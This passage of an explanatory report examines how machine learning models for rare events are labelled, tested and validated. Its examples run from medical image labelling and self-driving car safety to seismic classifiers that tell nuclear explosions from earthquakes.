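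*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 tropical cyclones compared from 2025. But FGN still underestimated peak winds, and its stated uncertainty was somewhat inaccurate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) attributes this kind of underestimation to the training loss and the data, and argues that the network's design matters little. For instance, a model that minimises squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst of them.

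### Mistakes in the labels

When real events are rare, even a tiny rate of labelling mistakes can make most of the positive examples false. Suppose a million signals include ten real explosions, and people wrongly label one in 10,000 of the harmless signals as an explosion. About 110 signals will then be labelled as explosions, and about 100 of those labels will be wrong.

Labels from instruments can also be unreliable. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which contained 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both, and some rankings of forecasting models changed with the choice of reconstruction. The reconstructions agreed much better on moderately hot weather.

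People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. One cause is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they report one. This helps them be right more often, since an ambiguous image is probably harmless when targets are rare, but it is the wrong policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

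Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect with images of white blood cells. Participants had to pick out the cancerous cells, called "blasts". In an earlier laboratory experiment they reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of the blasts when only one image in ten showed one.

The usual safeguard is to ask several people and take the majority answer, but in that experiment a vote of seven missed more blasts than a typical individual did. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of seven people has a 30% chance of recognising a particular cell, a majority will recognise it only about 13% of the time.

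The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One image in five showed a blast. Users received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. When blasts were equally rare among the feedback images, people who answered yes or no missed 35–40% of the blasts, and the combined answers of nine people missed 28%. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, even though blasts were no more common among the images they had to label.

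Other participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, so the researchers could correct for their caution. Where the combined estimate was between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters of the images showed blasts. The researchers fitted a formula to the images with known answers and used it to raise such estimates. With this correction, the crowd missed only about 9% of blasts, and its false alarm rate was about 3%. But when the researchers corrected each person's answers separately, individuals missed more blasts than before.

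The errors carried over into AI models. Networks trained on the uncorrected yes/no labels missed 24% of the blasts in new images, slightly below the labels' own miss rate. Among the networks trained with low-blast feedback, those trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. In every case, the networks' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on.

The experiment tested amateurs on a target far more common than a nuclear explosion, so its results may not apply to seismic analysts. The correction also relied on 116 different images of blasts with known answers. An agency with records of six explosions could not fit such a formula with any confidence, and would probably want to use all six for training.

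## How can a model be tested when real events are few?

If an agency has recorded only six explosions and trains its model on all of them, it has none left for testing. It could instead train the model on explosions from elsewhere and test it on the six. A test of this size is realistic, since North Korea declared six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But even if the model detected all six, that would be only weak evidence that it detects explosions reliably.

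### What a perfect score proves

If the model's true detection rate is d, and each explosion is a separate trial, the chance of detecting all six is d^6. A model that detects 90% of explosions in the long run would manage this 53% of the time, and a model that detects 70% would still manage it 12% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates at which so good a result would have had less than a 5% chance. The lowest rate that survives is the solution of d^6 = 0.05, which is

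d = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

Statisticians call 61% the one-sided 95% confidence limit. A model that misses nearly four explosions in ten could plausibly have achieved the perfect score.

To show at the same confidence that a model detects at least 99% of explosions, developers need enough successes that a 99% model would have had at most a 5% chance of avoiding a miss. That requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so

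n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

or 299 explosions without a miss. If the model misses one, the number rises to 473.

| Explosions in the test | Lowest plausible detection rate, no misses | Lowest plausible detection rate, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 42% |
| 12 | 78% | 66% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

These limits are based only on the number of hits and misses. A seismologist who knows why explosions produce the pattern the model detects may have good reason, from physics rather than from the test, to expect better than 61%.

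If a model raises no alarm on n harmless signals, the highest plausible false alarm rate f satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05. For small f, ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so f ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". A model that raised no alarms on 10,000 earthquakes would show a false alarm rate below about 3 in 10,000. The imaginary network with ten explosions needed a rate of about nine in a million. To demonstrate that rate, its developers would need to test it on about 333,000 harmless signals and get no alarms.

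### Many records, few events

Seismologists do have archives of that size. INSTANCE, a public set of Italian data, contains about 824,000 earthquake records. But several stations record each earthquake, so the records come from only about 54,000 earthquakes and are not the separate trials that the calculations above assume.

If 50 stations record each of the six explosions and the model classifies all 300 records correctly, treating the records as 300 independent trials would put the lower limit on its detection rate at 99%. But an explosion that is unusually easy to recognise is probably easy at most stations, so the records are not independent. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of records per event and r is the correlation between results for the same event. With r = 0.5, the 300 records count as 300/25.5,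 or about 12 independent trials, and the lower limit drops to 78%. With r = 1, they count as six. The 30-second windows in the Los Alamos reactor experiment had the same weakness.

Related records also cause data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Developers commonly shuffle all their records, train on 80% and test on the other 20%. INSTANCE has about 15 records per earthquake. If one record from a typical earthquake is in the test set, the chance that the other 14 are too is 0.2^14, or about one in six billion. Almost every such test record therefore comes from an earthquake that also appears in the training set, and a model can score well by recognising earthquakes it was trained on.

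Myren, Parikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* that records can also resemble one another because they have similar sources, nearby stations or similar paths through the Earth. Keeping each event's records together therefore removes only part of the leakage. Developers can hold back larger units for testing, and the choice of unit affects what the score means.

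| Data held back for testing | Related data still in training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | Other records of the same events | Performance on more records of known events |
| Whole events | Other events from the same places and stations | Performance on new events in a familiar region |
| Whole regions | Events elsewhere from the same years | Performance in a new region |
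| Whole periods | Earlier events from the same places | Performance on future events, as instruments and background noise change |

A monitoring agency worried about a first nuclear test at an unknown site needs a model that has been evaluated on a region held out of training. Scores usually fall in this kind of evaluation, as they have for seismic classifiers. With very few events, the stricter splits may be impossible. All six North Korean nuclear tests took place at one site, Punggye-ri, so holding out that region removes all of them from training. If the developer has no data on other explosions, the model has no positive examples to learn from.

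One compromise is to train six models, each on five explosions, and test each model on the explosion left out of its training data. This uses every explosion for both training and testing, but it still provides only six trials. The six models also share most of their training data, and none of them is the final model, which the developer would train on all six explosions.

### Why ordinary validation fails

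In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard practice of holding back a random sample for testing does not suit nonproliferation. The team came from the Sandia, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest national laboratories in the US.

Testing a model on a random sample is fair only if the sample represents the cases the model will meet. It may be impossible to draw such a sample when events are sparse, classes are badly unbalanced and the important cases belong to small, specialised groups. Cross-validation rotates the held-back portion of the data so that each example serves in turn as test data. This makes better use of a small pool but cannot supply kinds of event that the pool lacks.

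The usual scores are also a poor guide to decisions. An analyst may need high accuracy, trustworthy probabilities and an explanation, and users will weigh these differently. Developers who try to meet these demands with little data tend to test the model repeatedly on the same held-back examples, adjusting it each time. The examples then influence the design even though the model never trains on them.

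A model with a true detection rate of 61% has a 5% chance of detecting all six test explosions. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one gets a perfect score. Real variants of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but the chosen model's perfect score no longer supports a lower limit of 61% on its detection rate.

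Anderson and colleagues offer no complete solution, but one approach they describe is to hold the secondary requirements equal and compare models on the rest. Researchers at Pacific Northwest did this with a language model that sorts scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines. They tuned three ways of estimating uncertainty until all had a calibration error of about 0.13. Accuracy was then nearly the same, between 67.3% and 68.7%, but the methods differed in coverage and speed, which accuracy doesn't measure. Each method gives a set of plausible disciplines for each abstract, and coverage, the share of sets that contained the right one, ranged from 70.4% to 83.3%. The method with the best coverage took 217 minutes to produce its estimates, while the other two took under three.

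Another comparison in the same paper shows how little a small test can establish. Oak Ridge researchers tested a method for making a signal classifier less sensitive to noise, and at a low noise level accuracy rose from 84.38% to 87.50%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test probably used 32 examples. If so, the improvement was from 27 correct answers to 28. The new method did better at six of the eight noise levels, but by at most five examples, which is weak support for the claim that it can "greatly enhance the robustness" of the model.

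Testing also has to continue after an agency starts to use a model, because the incoming data change. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching the distribution of the model's probabilities and rechecking its calibration. For rare events, a rise in false alarms would show up quickly in the daily flow of harmless signals, but a fall in the detection rate could go unnoticed for years because there would be no new explosions to miss. Analysts can also check whether the model's explanations still look sensible, but explanations can look plausible even when the answer is wrong, as they did when one network at Oak Ridge answered "curtains".

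### Good curves and poor precision

Developers often summarise a classifier's performance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They vary the threshold and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at each setting. A perfect model's curve passes through the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless signal, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

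Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether explosions make up half of the signals or one in 100,000. The model from the earlier example, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, is very near the ideal corner. Its precision would be 98.9% on a test set with equal numbers of explosions and harmless signals, but it was 0.09% on the imaginary network. Half of that network's alarms would be genuine only if the threshold were in roughly the leftmost 0.001% of the graph, a strip that is too thin to see and adds almost nothing to the area under the curve.

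A curve of precision against detection rate shows how a model trades false alarms against missed events, provided that the test set has a realistic base rate or the developers correct for it. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods of predicting dangerous moments tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss real dangers.

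An early seismic classifier from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California illustrates the difficulty. In *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Magana-Zook took events from a global catalogue and downloaded a record from each station within 10 degrees of the event, from 15 seconds before the first compressional (P) wave to 15 seconds after the first shear (S) wave. After quality checks, Magana-Zook converted the records into pictures of their frequencies over time and used them to train a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences. The network had an accuracy of 98%, a precision of 98.56% and a detection rate of 97.46%. An abstract about the project, *Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2017), gives an average accuracy of 96.92% on a balanced set of 30,002 examples.

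Magana-Zook still judged the model not accurate enough to handle millions of records a day, because it labelled some explosions as earthquakes. The poster calls false positives "mere annoyances" in this work but false negatives "unacceptable". At a detection rate of 97.46%, the model misses about one explosion record in 39.

The false alarms deserve more concern than that. The three scores are consistent with a balanced test set, which would put the false alarm rate at 0.9746 × (1 − 0.9856)/0.9856, or about 1.4%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,500 on the imaginary network would be real. An agency receiving several million records a day would have tens of thousands of false alarms to review each day.

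The scores may understate how well the system detects explosions, because they apply to single records. If several stations record an explosion, the system could still detect it despite a mistake on one station's record. But the scores may also be too high, because the data include a record from every nearby station. A random split would put records of the same event in both the training and test sets, and the poster mentions no step to prevent that.

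### Comparing models at different training sizes

Developers also use tests to choose between models, and small data sets make this risky even when the test is large. Myren and colleagues studied the problem with PhaseNet, a network that identifies when a P wave arrives at a station. They compared three ways of training it. One started from random settings and used only Italian data. The other two used transfer learning, in which the network first trained on about a million earthquake records from a worldwide collection and then adapted to the Italian data. One of these let the whole network adapt, and the other froze half of it.

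To limit leakage between training and test data, the researchers divided Italy's earthquakes into 20 geographical clusters. They held back the four northernmost and four southernmost clusters for testing and trained on 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the central ones, using 636 earthquakes from each. For each number of clusters, they drew 12 selections of training data and trained each of the three models four times from different starting points. They tested all 720 trained networks on 49,516 earthquake records.

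The best approach depended on the amount of training data. With one cluster, the fully adaptable transfer model had the highest average detection rate, but with three or more, the model trained only on Italian data overtook it. The half-frozen model, which the team had expected to do best with little data, did worst. All three improved most between one cluster and three, and gained less and less after that.

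Training each model only once could give the wrong ranking. A developer with one cluster who picked the model with the highest detection rate had a 2% chance of choosing the half-frozen model, although it was much worse on average. With three or more clusters, most of the variation came from randomness in training rather than the choice of data. This is partly a result of the design, because every selection of 12 clusters from the 12 available contains the same regions.

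Even the smallest training set had 636 earthquakes and nearly 9,000 records. With only six or twelve events, both kinds of variation would presumably be much larger, and nobody has tested how the ranking would change. A developer who reports that one explosion classifier beats another should at least train each several times and report the spread in results.

### Counting crashes that seldom happen

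The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars, where the rare event is a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That figure comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

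At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a decade later its successor, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million miles, enough only if nobody dies, that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible to cover before release. But WaymoDrove those miles after release, while carrying passengers.

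Companies can get more evidence from the same number of miles driven by counting events that are more common than deaths. Waymo (2026) counts crashes that caused death or serious injury, and calculates that its cars had 94% fewer of them than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These crashes are a kind of surrogate event, so the comparisons support a conclusion about deaths only if deaths fall along with them.

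A good average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. Waymo's fleet had a good record over hundreds of millions of miles. But in November 2026 the company suspended driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

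### Importance sampling

Testers can use simulation to make rare dangerous events happen more often than they do in reality, then correct their estimates for the increased frequency. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for treating safety as a probability. Correct driving is hard to define for every situation, since a car might reasonably run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Testers can instead estimate how often some measure of safety falls below a chosen limit in normal traffic.

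In importance sampling, testers draw situations from an artificial distribution q in which dangers are frequent, instead of the real distribution P. They then weight each result by how much more or less likely the situation is in reality:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × A(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

Here xᵢ is the i-th simulated situation, and A is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose that another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in a million, and that the car under test crashes on half of those trips and never otherwise. Ordinary simulation would produce, on average, one crash in two million trips. If the testers make the cut-in happen on half of all trips, 1,000 trips will produce about 250 crashes. They weight each crash by 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, so their estimate of the crash rate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million. They get the right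 answer from 1,000 trips, provided that they know how often drivers really cut in.

Real traffic is much harder to treat this way because many vehicles each make many choices. The weight for a whole trip is the product of the ratios for all those choices, so it varies far more than any single ratio. If the square of each ratio averages 1.1, the square of the product of 100 independent ratios averages 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. A few trips with very large weights then largely determine the estimate.

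Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the combination of rare events and very many variables is the central obstacle to safe self-driving. Their "curse of rarity" affects training as well as testing. They consider a case in which the contributions of non-critical examples to training adjustments average to zero. If one example in a million is critical, leaving out the contributions of the rest would reduce the variance of the calculated adjustment at least a millionfold. The proof assumes that critical and non-critical examples have equally variable effects on the adjustment, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true mainly at the start of training. They add that standard remedies for unbalanced data cope with ratios up to about a thousand to one, but the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

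One way to avoid this problem is to alter as little of the traffic as possible. The simulator in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets every vehicle behave normally until a dangerous moment arises. It then makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely for the single vehicle that poses the greatest threat. The ratio is 1 everywhere else, so the weights stay manageable. An earlier version cut test time by a factor of thousands, according to the University of Michigan (2023).

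Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found specific faults. In one, a vehicle edging into a roundabout caused Autoware to replan its path and get stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the error after the team reported it.

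The result is useful for Autoware but is a weak test of importance sampling, because at one crash every 332 miles, ordinary simulation would have found about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles. Importance sampling matters most for systems at least as safe as a human driver, and its estimates for them would depend much more on modelling rare behaviour accurately.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a much better driver, the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In 2,000 ordinary simulations of another vehicle cutting in, the truck never crashed. By the rule of three, its crash rate in that scenario could still be as high as 0.15%. The team then used two search methods that learn which errors in the truck's perception lead to a collision. One caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but mostly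 through variations on a few very unlikely patterns of error. The other caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, through errors about as likely as those in the ordinary simulations. The team judged that the truck could not have avoided four of the nine and blamed the planner for the other five. The search results are not crash rates, because the team did not weight the collisions by how likely they would be in real conditions.

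### What accelerated tests assume

An importance-sampling estimate depends on the accuracy of P, the model of reality, and P is least certain for rare behaviour. Liu and colleagues had plenty of data on normal driving but few recorded crashes. They therefore assumed that crashes happen because drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the frequency of these lapses to fit crash statistics. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence for the assumption, because the team had tuned the simulator to fit such statistics. The simulator could produce the right crash rate even if real crashes have other causes, and a self-driving car may respond differently to those causes.

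The artificial distribution also has to include every way the system can fail. If the testers never simulate a certain kind of danger, weighting cannot correct for the omission. The estimated crash rate will be too low, and nothing in the results will show it. In the Autoware tests, the team gave the system the true positions of surrounding vehicles, so the crash rate excludes crashes that perception errors would cause. Warner and colleagues did include perception errors, but as random noise centred on the true position. They argue that any sensor meeting the same specification should be at least as safe, but this may not hold for a sensor with small, persistent errors, such as one that always places the other vehicle slightly too far away.

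An accelerated test of an explosion detector would need similar assumptions. Physicists can simulate the signals from explosions of different sizes, at different depths and in different kinds of rock, and measure how often the detector catches each kind. To combine those results into one detection rate, they would need to know how likely a government is to choose each combination. Traffic records give engineers at least a starting point for P, but a government planning a secret test can deliberately choose conditions in which detectors perform poorly.

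The method works better for measuring false alarms. Harmless signals are plentiful, so developers can learn how often most kinds occur, test heavily on the kinds that most resemble explosions, and then weight the results by how often each kind really occurs.

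## How well do trained models tell explosions from earthquakes?

Developers of an explosion detector can use physics as well as examples. Explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently for known physical reasons, and seismologists used the difference for years before anyone trained a deep network on it.

### Why the waves differ

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions. This squeezes the rock and sends out compressional (P) waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In most earthquakes, blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, producing strong shear (S) waves that move the ground from side to side. S waves travel more slowly, so a seismometer records the P waves first.

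The P/S ratio is the strength of the P waves divided by the strength of the S waves, and it is usually higher for explosions. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compares two magnitude 5.7 events in Nevada, a 1982 nuclear test called Atrisco and a 1993 earthquake. A station about 300 km away in Utah recorded a strong train of S waves through the Earth's crust from the earthquake, but no such train from the explosion.

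In uniform rock, a perfectly spherical explosion would make no S waves. Real explosions produce some S-wave energy, and physicists cannot yet predict how much. Experiments in Nevada suggest that an explosion in hard rock causes movement along existing cracks, which creates high-frequency S waves. At lower frequencies, S waves seem to come mostly from other waves that scatter near the source and turn into S waves. This may be why the ratio works much better above about 2 hertz (cycles per second) than below.

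The ratio also depends on the route the waves take. Walter and colleagues corrected for the energy that waves lose along it, and left out routes under the Sea of Japan, where oceanic crust can block the S waves. With those precautions, the ratio at one station in northeast China separated all six of North Korea's declared tests from the region's earthquakes. An older method, which compares waves that travel along the surface with waves that travel through the Earth's interior, had trouble with the same tests.

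The P/S ratio has failed elsewhere, for example on some unusually deep Soviet nuclear tests. It also can't identify every kind of event by itself. About eight and a half minutes after North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, the ground near the site apparently collapsed into the cavity left by the bomb. The collapse had a P/S ratio like an earthquake's, so Walter and colleagues needed a second ratio, of low-frequency to high-frequency S waves, to distinguish it from an earthquake.

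### What the monitoring network records

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations worldwide, which record ground motion continuously. It also provides for stations that detect sound in the air and oceans and others that sample the air for radioactive material. When several seismic stations detect a signal within a short time, software at the International Data Centre in Vienna determines whether one event could have caused all the signals, and where it happened. Experts then review the resulting list of events.

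The automatic list comes out quickly but is unreliable. In the data used for *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. Many of the rejected events were unrelated signals that the software had wrongly grouped. A classifier for explosions therefore has to handle false events as well as earthquakes and quarry blasts.

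Modern digital stations have recorded very few nuclear explosions, because nearly all of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place before 1997. About three-quarters of the tests were underground. Many of the older recordings are analogue, so researchers have to digitise them before a model can use them. In March 2024, the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* described North Korea as the only country known to have tested underground this century, leaving aside a disputed event on 22 June 2020.

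### Ninety explosions in four regions

Records of chemical explosions are easier to get. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 90 from four parts of the western United States. Five came from the Source Physics Experiment, a series of underground explosions that US laboratories set off in Nevada to study how explosions generate seismic waves. Geologists set off the rest to map the crust beneath mountains, a volcano and a fault zone.

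| Region | Explosions | Earthquakes | Explosion records | Earthquake records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 5 | 110 | 149 | 2,216 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 19 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St. Helens, Washington | 23 | 91 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 76 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

(The 76 earthquakes in the official list for the Salton Sea included six explosions that somebody had mislabelled.)

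The researchers cut 50-second pieces from the records, 21 from each explosion record and five from each earthquake record. Each piece started at a random moment up to five seconds before the event. This gave them 178,059 explosion pieces and 173,385 earthquake pieces. The extra pieces corrected the imbalance between the classes but added no new explosions, and each explosion supplied nearly 2,000 pieces on average.

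The team then compared three models. The first was a neural network that took the ground motion itself as input and reduced it to 128 numbers. The second used only the P/S ratio, measured between 10 and 18 hertz. The third used a final layer to combine the network's 128 numbers with features calculated from the ratio, and the weight given to each was learned in training. All three classified one station's record at a time.

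The researchers first tested the models on records from the same regions as the training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect model. The network alone and the combined model both scored 0.99, and the ratio alone scored 0.872.

The two scores of 0.99 probably overestimate performance on new explosions, even in those regions. The team split the records at random, and an average explosion had about 94 station records, so nearly every explosion in the test data must also have had records in the training data.

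Kong and colleagues also trained the models on three regions and tested them on the fourth, holding out each region in turn and training from five random starting points each time. With the Salton Sea held out, the network alone and the combined model both did much worse than before, while the ratio did only slightly worse. The combined model still did better than either the network or the ratio alone in all four regions.

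The network had probably learned shortcuts specific to its training regions. The ratio is a cruder measure, but it reflects a difference between explosions and earthquakes that stays roughly the same from place to place. An ordinary random test could not have shown this, because adding the ratio made almost no difference in familiar regions.

The experiment's four regions are a small sample of possible new places, and one had only five explosions. The team used only records clear enough to give a valid P/S ratio, and a faint event may not produce such a record. The test may also understate how useful the ratio is, because seismologists normally average it over many stations. The explosions were all shallow and between magnitude 0.6 and 2.3, while some of the earthquakes reached 4.4. A network could therefore have gained part of its accuracy from depth or size, but a government planning a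 nuclear test can choose both.

Kong and colleagues also added a second physical measurement that is sensitive to depth, the difference between two ways of calculating an event's magnitude. It helped slightly in Nevada and Wyoming, but the overall improvement was negligible.

### Quarry blasts and changes of place

Models could already classify events accurately in familiar regions by 1990. Kong and colleagues note that a small neural network that year correctly classified 97% of events when separating Nevada's nuclear tests from earthquakes. Recent models for quarry and mine blasts, which are far more plentiful than nuclear tests, are also highly accurate in the regions where they were trained but less accurate elsewhere.

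Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, studied seismic records from around the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden. Networks trained on local data were at least 90% accurate at telling apart any two of earthquakes, mine blasts and other events caused by mining. Neither the P/S amplitude ratio nor a network trained on American explosions and earthquakes reached 90% accuracy at Kiruna.

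The rock may not explain the Swedish result. The American explosions were single charges near the surface, whereas the mine fires many charges in quick succession at a depth of 800 to 900 metres. Rathnayaka and colleagues leave open which difference mattered more. Kong's team used only single charges, so firing style cannot explain the drop between its regions. The American experiment is the closer comparison for a nuclear test, which is also a single explosion.

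The instruments can also differ from those that recorded the training data. Chien and Liu (2026), in *Effectively Distinguishing Blast and Earthquake Sources in Eastern Canada*, tested another team's ready-made network on Canadian records and found it less than 90% accurate. They point out that many Canadian stations had recorded ground motion 40 times a second, while the network was designed for 100, and that the stations were far apart and their signals weak.

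Chien and Liu then trained their own network on Canadian data. They kept all records of an event on the same side of the split between training and test data. They combined the results from different stations, giving more weight to stations that were close or had clear signals. Over ten training runs, the system misclassified an average of 70 out of 2,600 test events, or about 2.7%.

That score is impressive, but part of it came from using the local time of each event. The team gave the network this information because quarries mostly blast during working hours, and it improved the scores of most of the models they tried. Using local time makes sense for cleaning up an earthquake catalogue, but it would be dangerous in a search for a secret nuclear test, since a government can test at any hour.

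Chien and Liu also found many quarry blasts whose S waves were clearly larger than their P waves. They suspect that complicated rock along the waves' paths, which averaged about 70 km, had strengthened the S waves. The P/S ratio transfers to new regions better than a network's learned features do, but it can also fail there.

### Four classes in the Pacific Northwest

Monitoring agencies also have to handle events that are neither earthquakes nor explosions. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 records from Washington and Oregon to compare models that sort signals into earthquakes, explosions, noise and "surface events" such as rockfalls and avalanches. Neural networks given images of a signal's frequencies were 92–94% accurate on a balanced test set. The best model using hand-picked measurements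 reached 89%, and hour of the day was among its most useful measurements.

The networks did worse on signals unlike those in their training data. One often labelled landslides from other parts of the world as explosions, and labelled explosions recorded close to the source as surface events. When the researchers added examples of both to the training set, this network got better at recognising the landslides but worse at recognising the nearby explosions. A different network did better with the enlarged set, though it still sometimes confused the two types. The paper also cites 2024 work by Maguire and colleagues, in which networks trained on data from several parts of the United States were about 90% accurate in areas outside their training data.

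The balanced test also understates the share of alarms that are false. Kharita and colleagues ran their best network on a larger set of events kept out of training, with 33,719 earthquakes and 3,490 explosions. It classified about 84% of the explosions and 87% of the earthquakes correctly, but it misclassified 4,528 earthquakes, most of them as explosions. It found about 2,900 real explosions, so its precision was at most 56% by the catalogue's labels. About one event in eleven in this set was an explosion. Nuclear tests are far rarer, so the same error rates would give lower precision.

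Some of the catalogue's labels were wrong. Six analysts reviewed 17 events that the catalogue listed as explosions but the network confidently classified as something else at several stations. All six agreed that five were earthquakes and that only four were explosions. The network's real precision may therefore be somewhat higher than its precision measured against the catalogue.

Building physics into a network may help, as it did for Kong's team. In *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026) added a branch that calculates the total energy of the shaking and the ratio of vertical to horizontal motion. The network was 97.56% accurate on 900 records and misclassified eight of 300 earthquakes as blasts. But the training and test records came from the same Pacific Northwest collection, and the team had kept only the clearer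 signals. The result is good evidence of accuracy in that region, but it gives a monitoring agency little evidence of how the network would perform in a new country.

### Networks trained on nuclear tests

Barama and Williams (2020), in *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors*, trained a network on records of actual nuclear tests. They assembled these records from declassified lists of tests and included digitised Soviet recordings. Their training data had 149,326 earthquake records and 3,523 nuclear ones. Nuclear explosions often show no visible S wave, so the researchers used only the P wave and trained a ten-layer network to classify it as an earthquake, a nuclear explosion or noise.

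Accuracy on the validation data rose above 95%. But nuclear explosions made up only 2.3% of the earthquake and explosion records. If the validation data had the same mix, a model that never identified an explosion could also have exceeded 95%, ignoring noise.

For a later version, published in 2023, Barama and colleagues kept North Korea's tests out of training so that they could try the network on a region and source-to-station routes absent from its training data. This is much closer to the problem of a first test at an unknown site.

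Barama and Kong (2025), in *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, extended the test to other sites. They adapted the network to stations closer to the explosions and added a branch for physical features, as Kong's team had done. Their poster, *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, reports that many nuclear tests took place at the same few locations under similar conditions. The team therefore separated the training and test data by location and by nuclear test, and balanced the classes at 25,170 training records each.

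Accuracy was about 90%, lower than in 2020. The stricter split may be one reason, but the distances had also changed, and Barama and Kong report that signals vary more at shorter range. The physical features brought only small gains. They helped less than in Kong's earlier experiment, possibly because the four listed on the poster do not include the P/S ratio.

An accuracy of 90% on separate records may be good enough to help an analyst, particularly if many stations record the event. But if the model misclassified one in ten explosion records and one in ten earthquake records, and one record in 100,000 came from an explosion, only about one explosion alarm in 11,000 would be genuine.

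Results near the North Korean site are weaker. In *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, a poster for the same 2025 conference, Alemayehu Jemberie of the US Air Force Technical Applications Center took a network trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to recognise events below magnitude 4 from pictures of their seismic signals. A small future test might fall in this range. The network correctly identified 83% of signals from events deeper than 5 km, but only 62% of those from shallower events.

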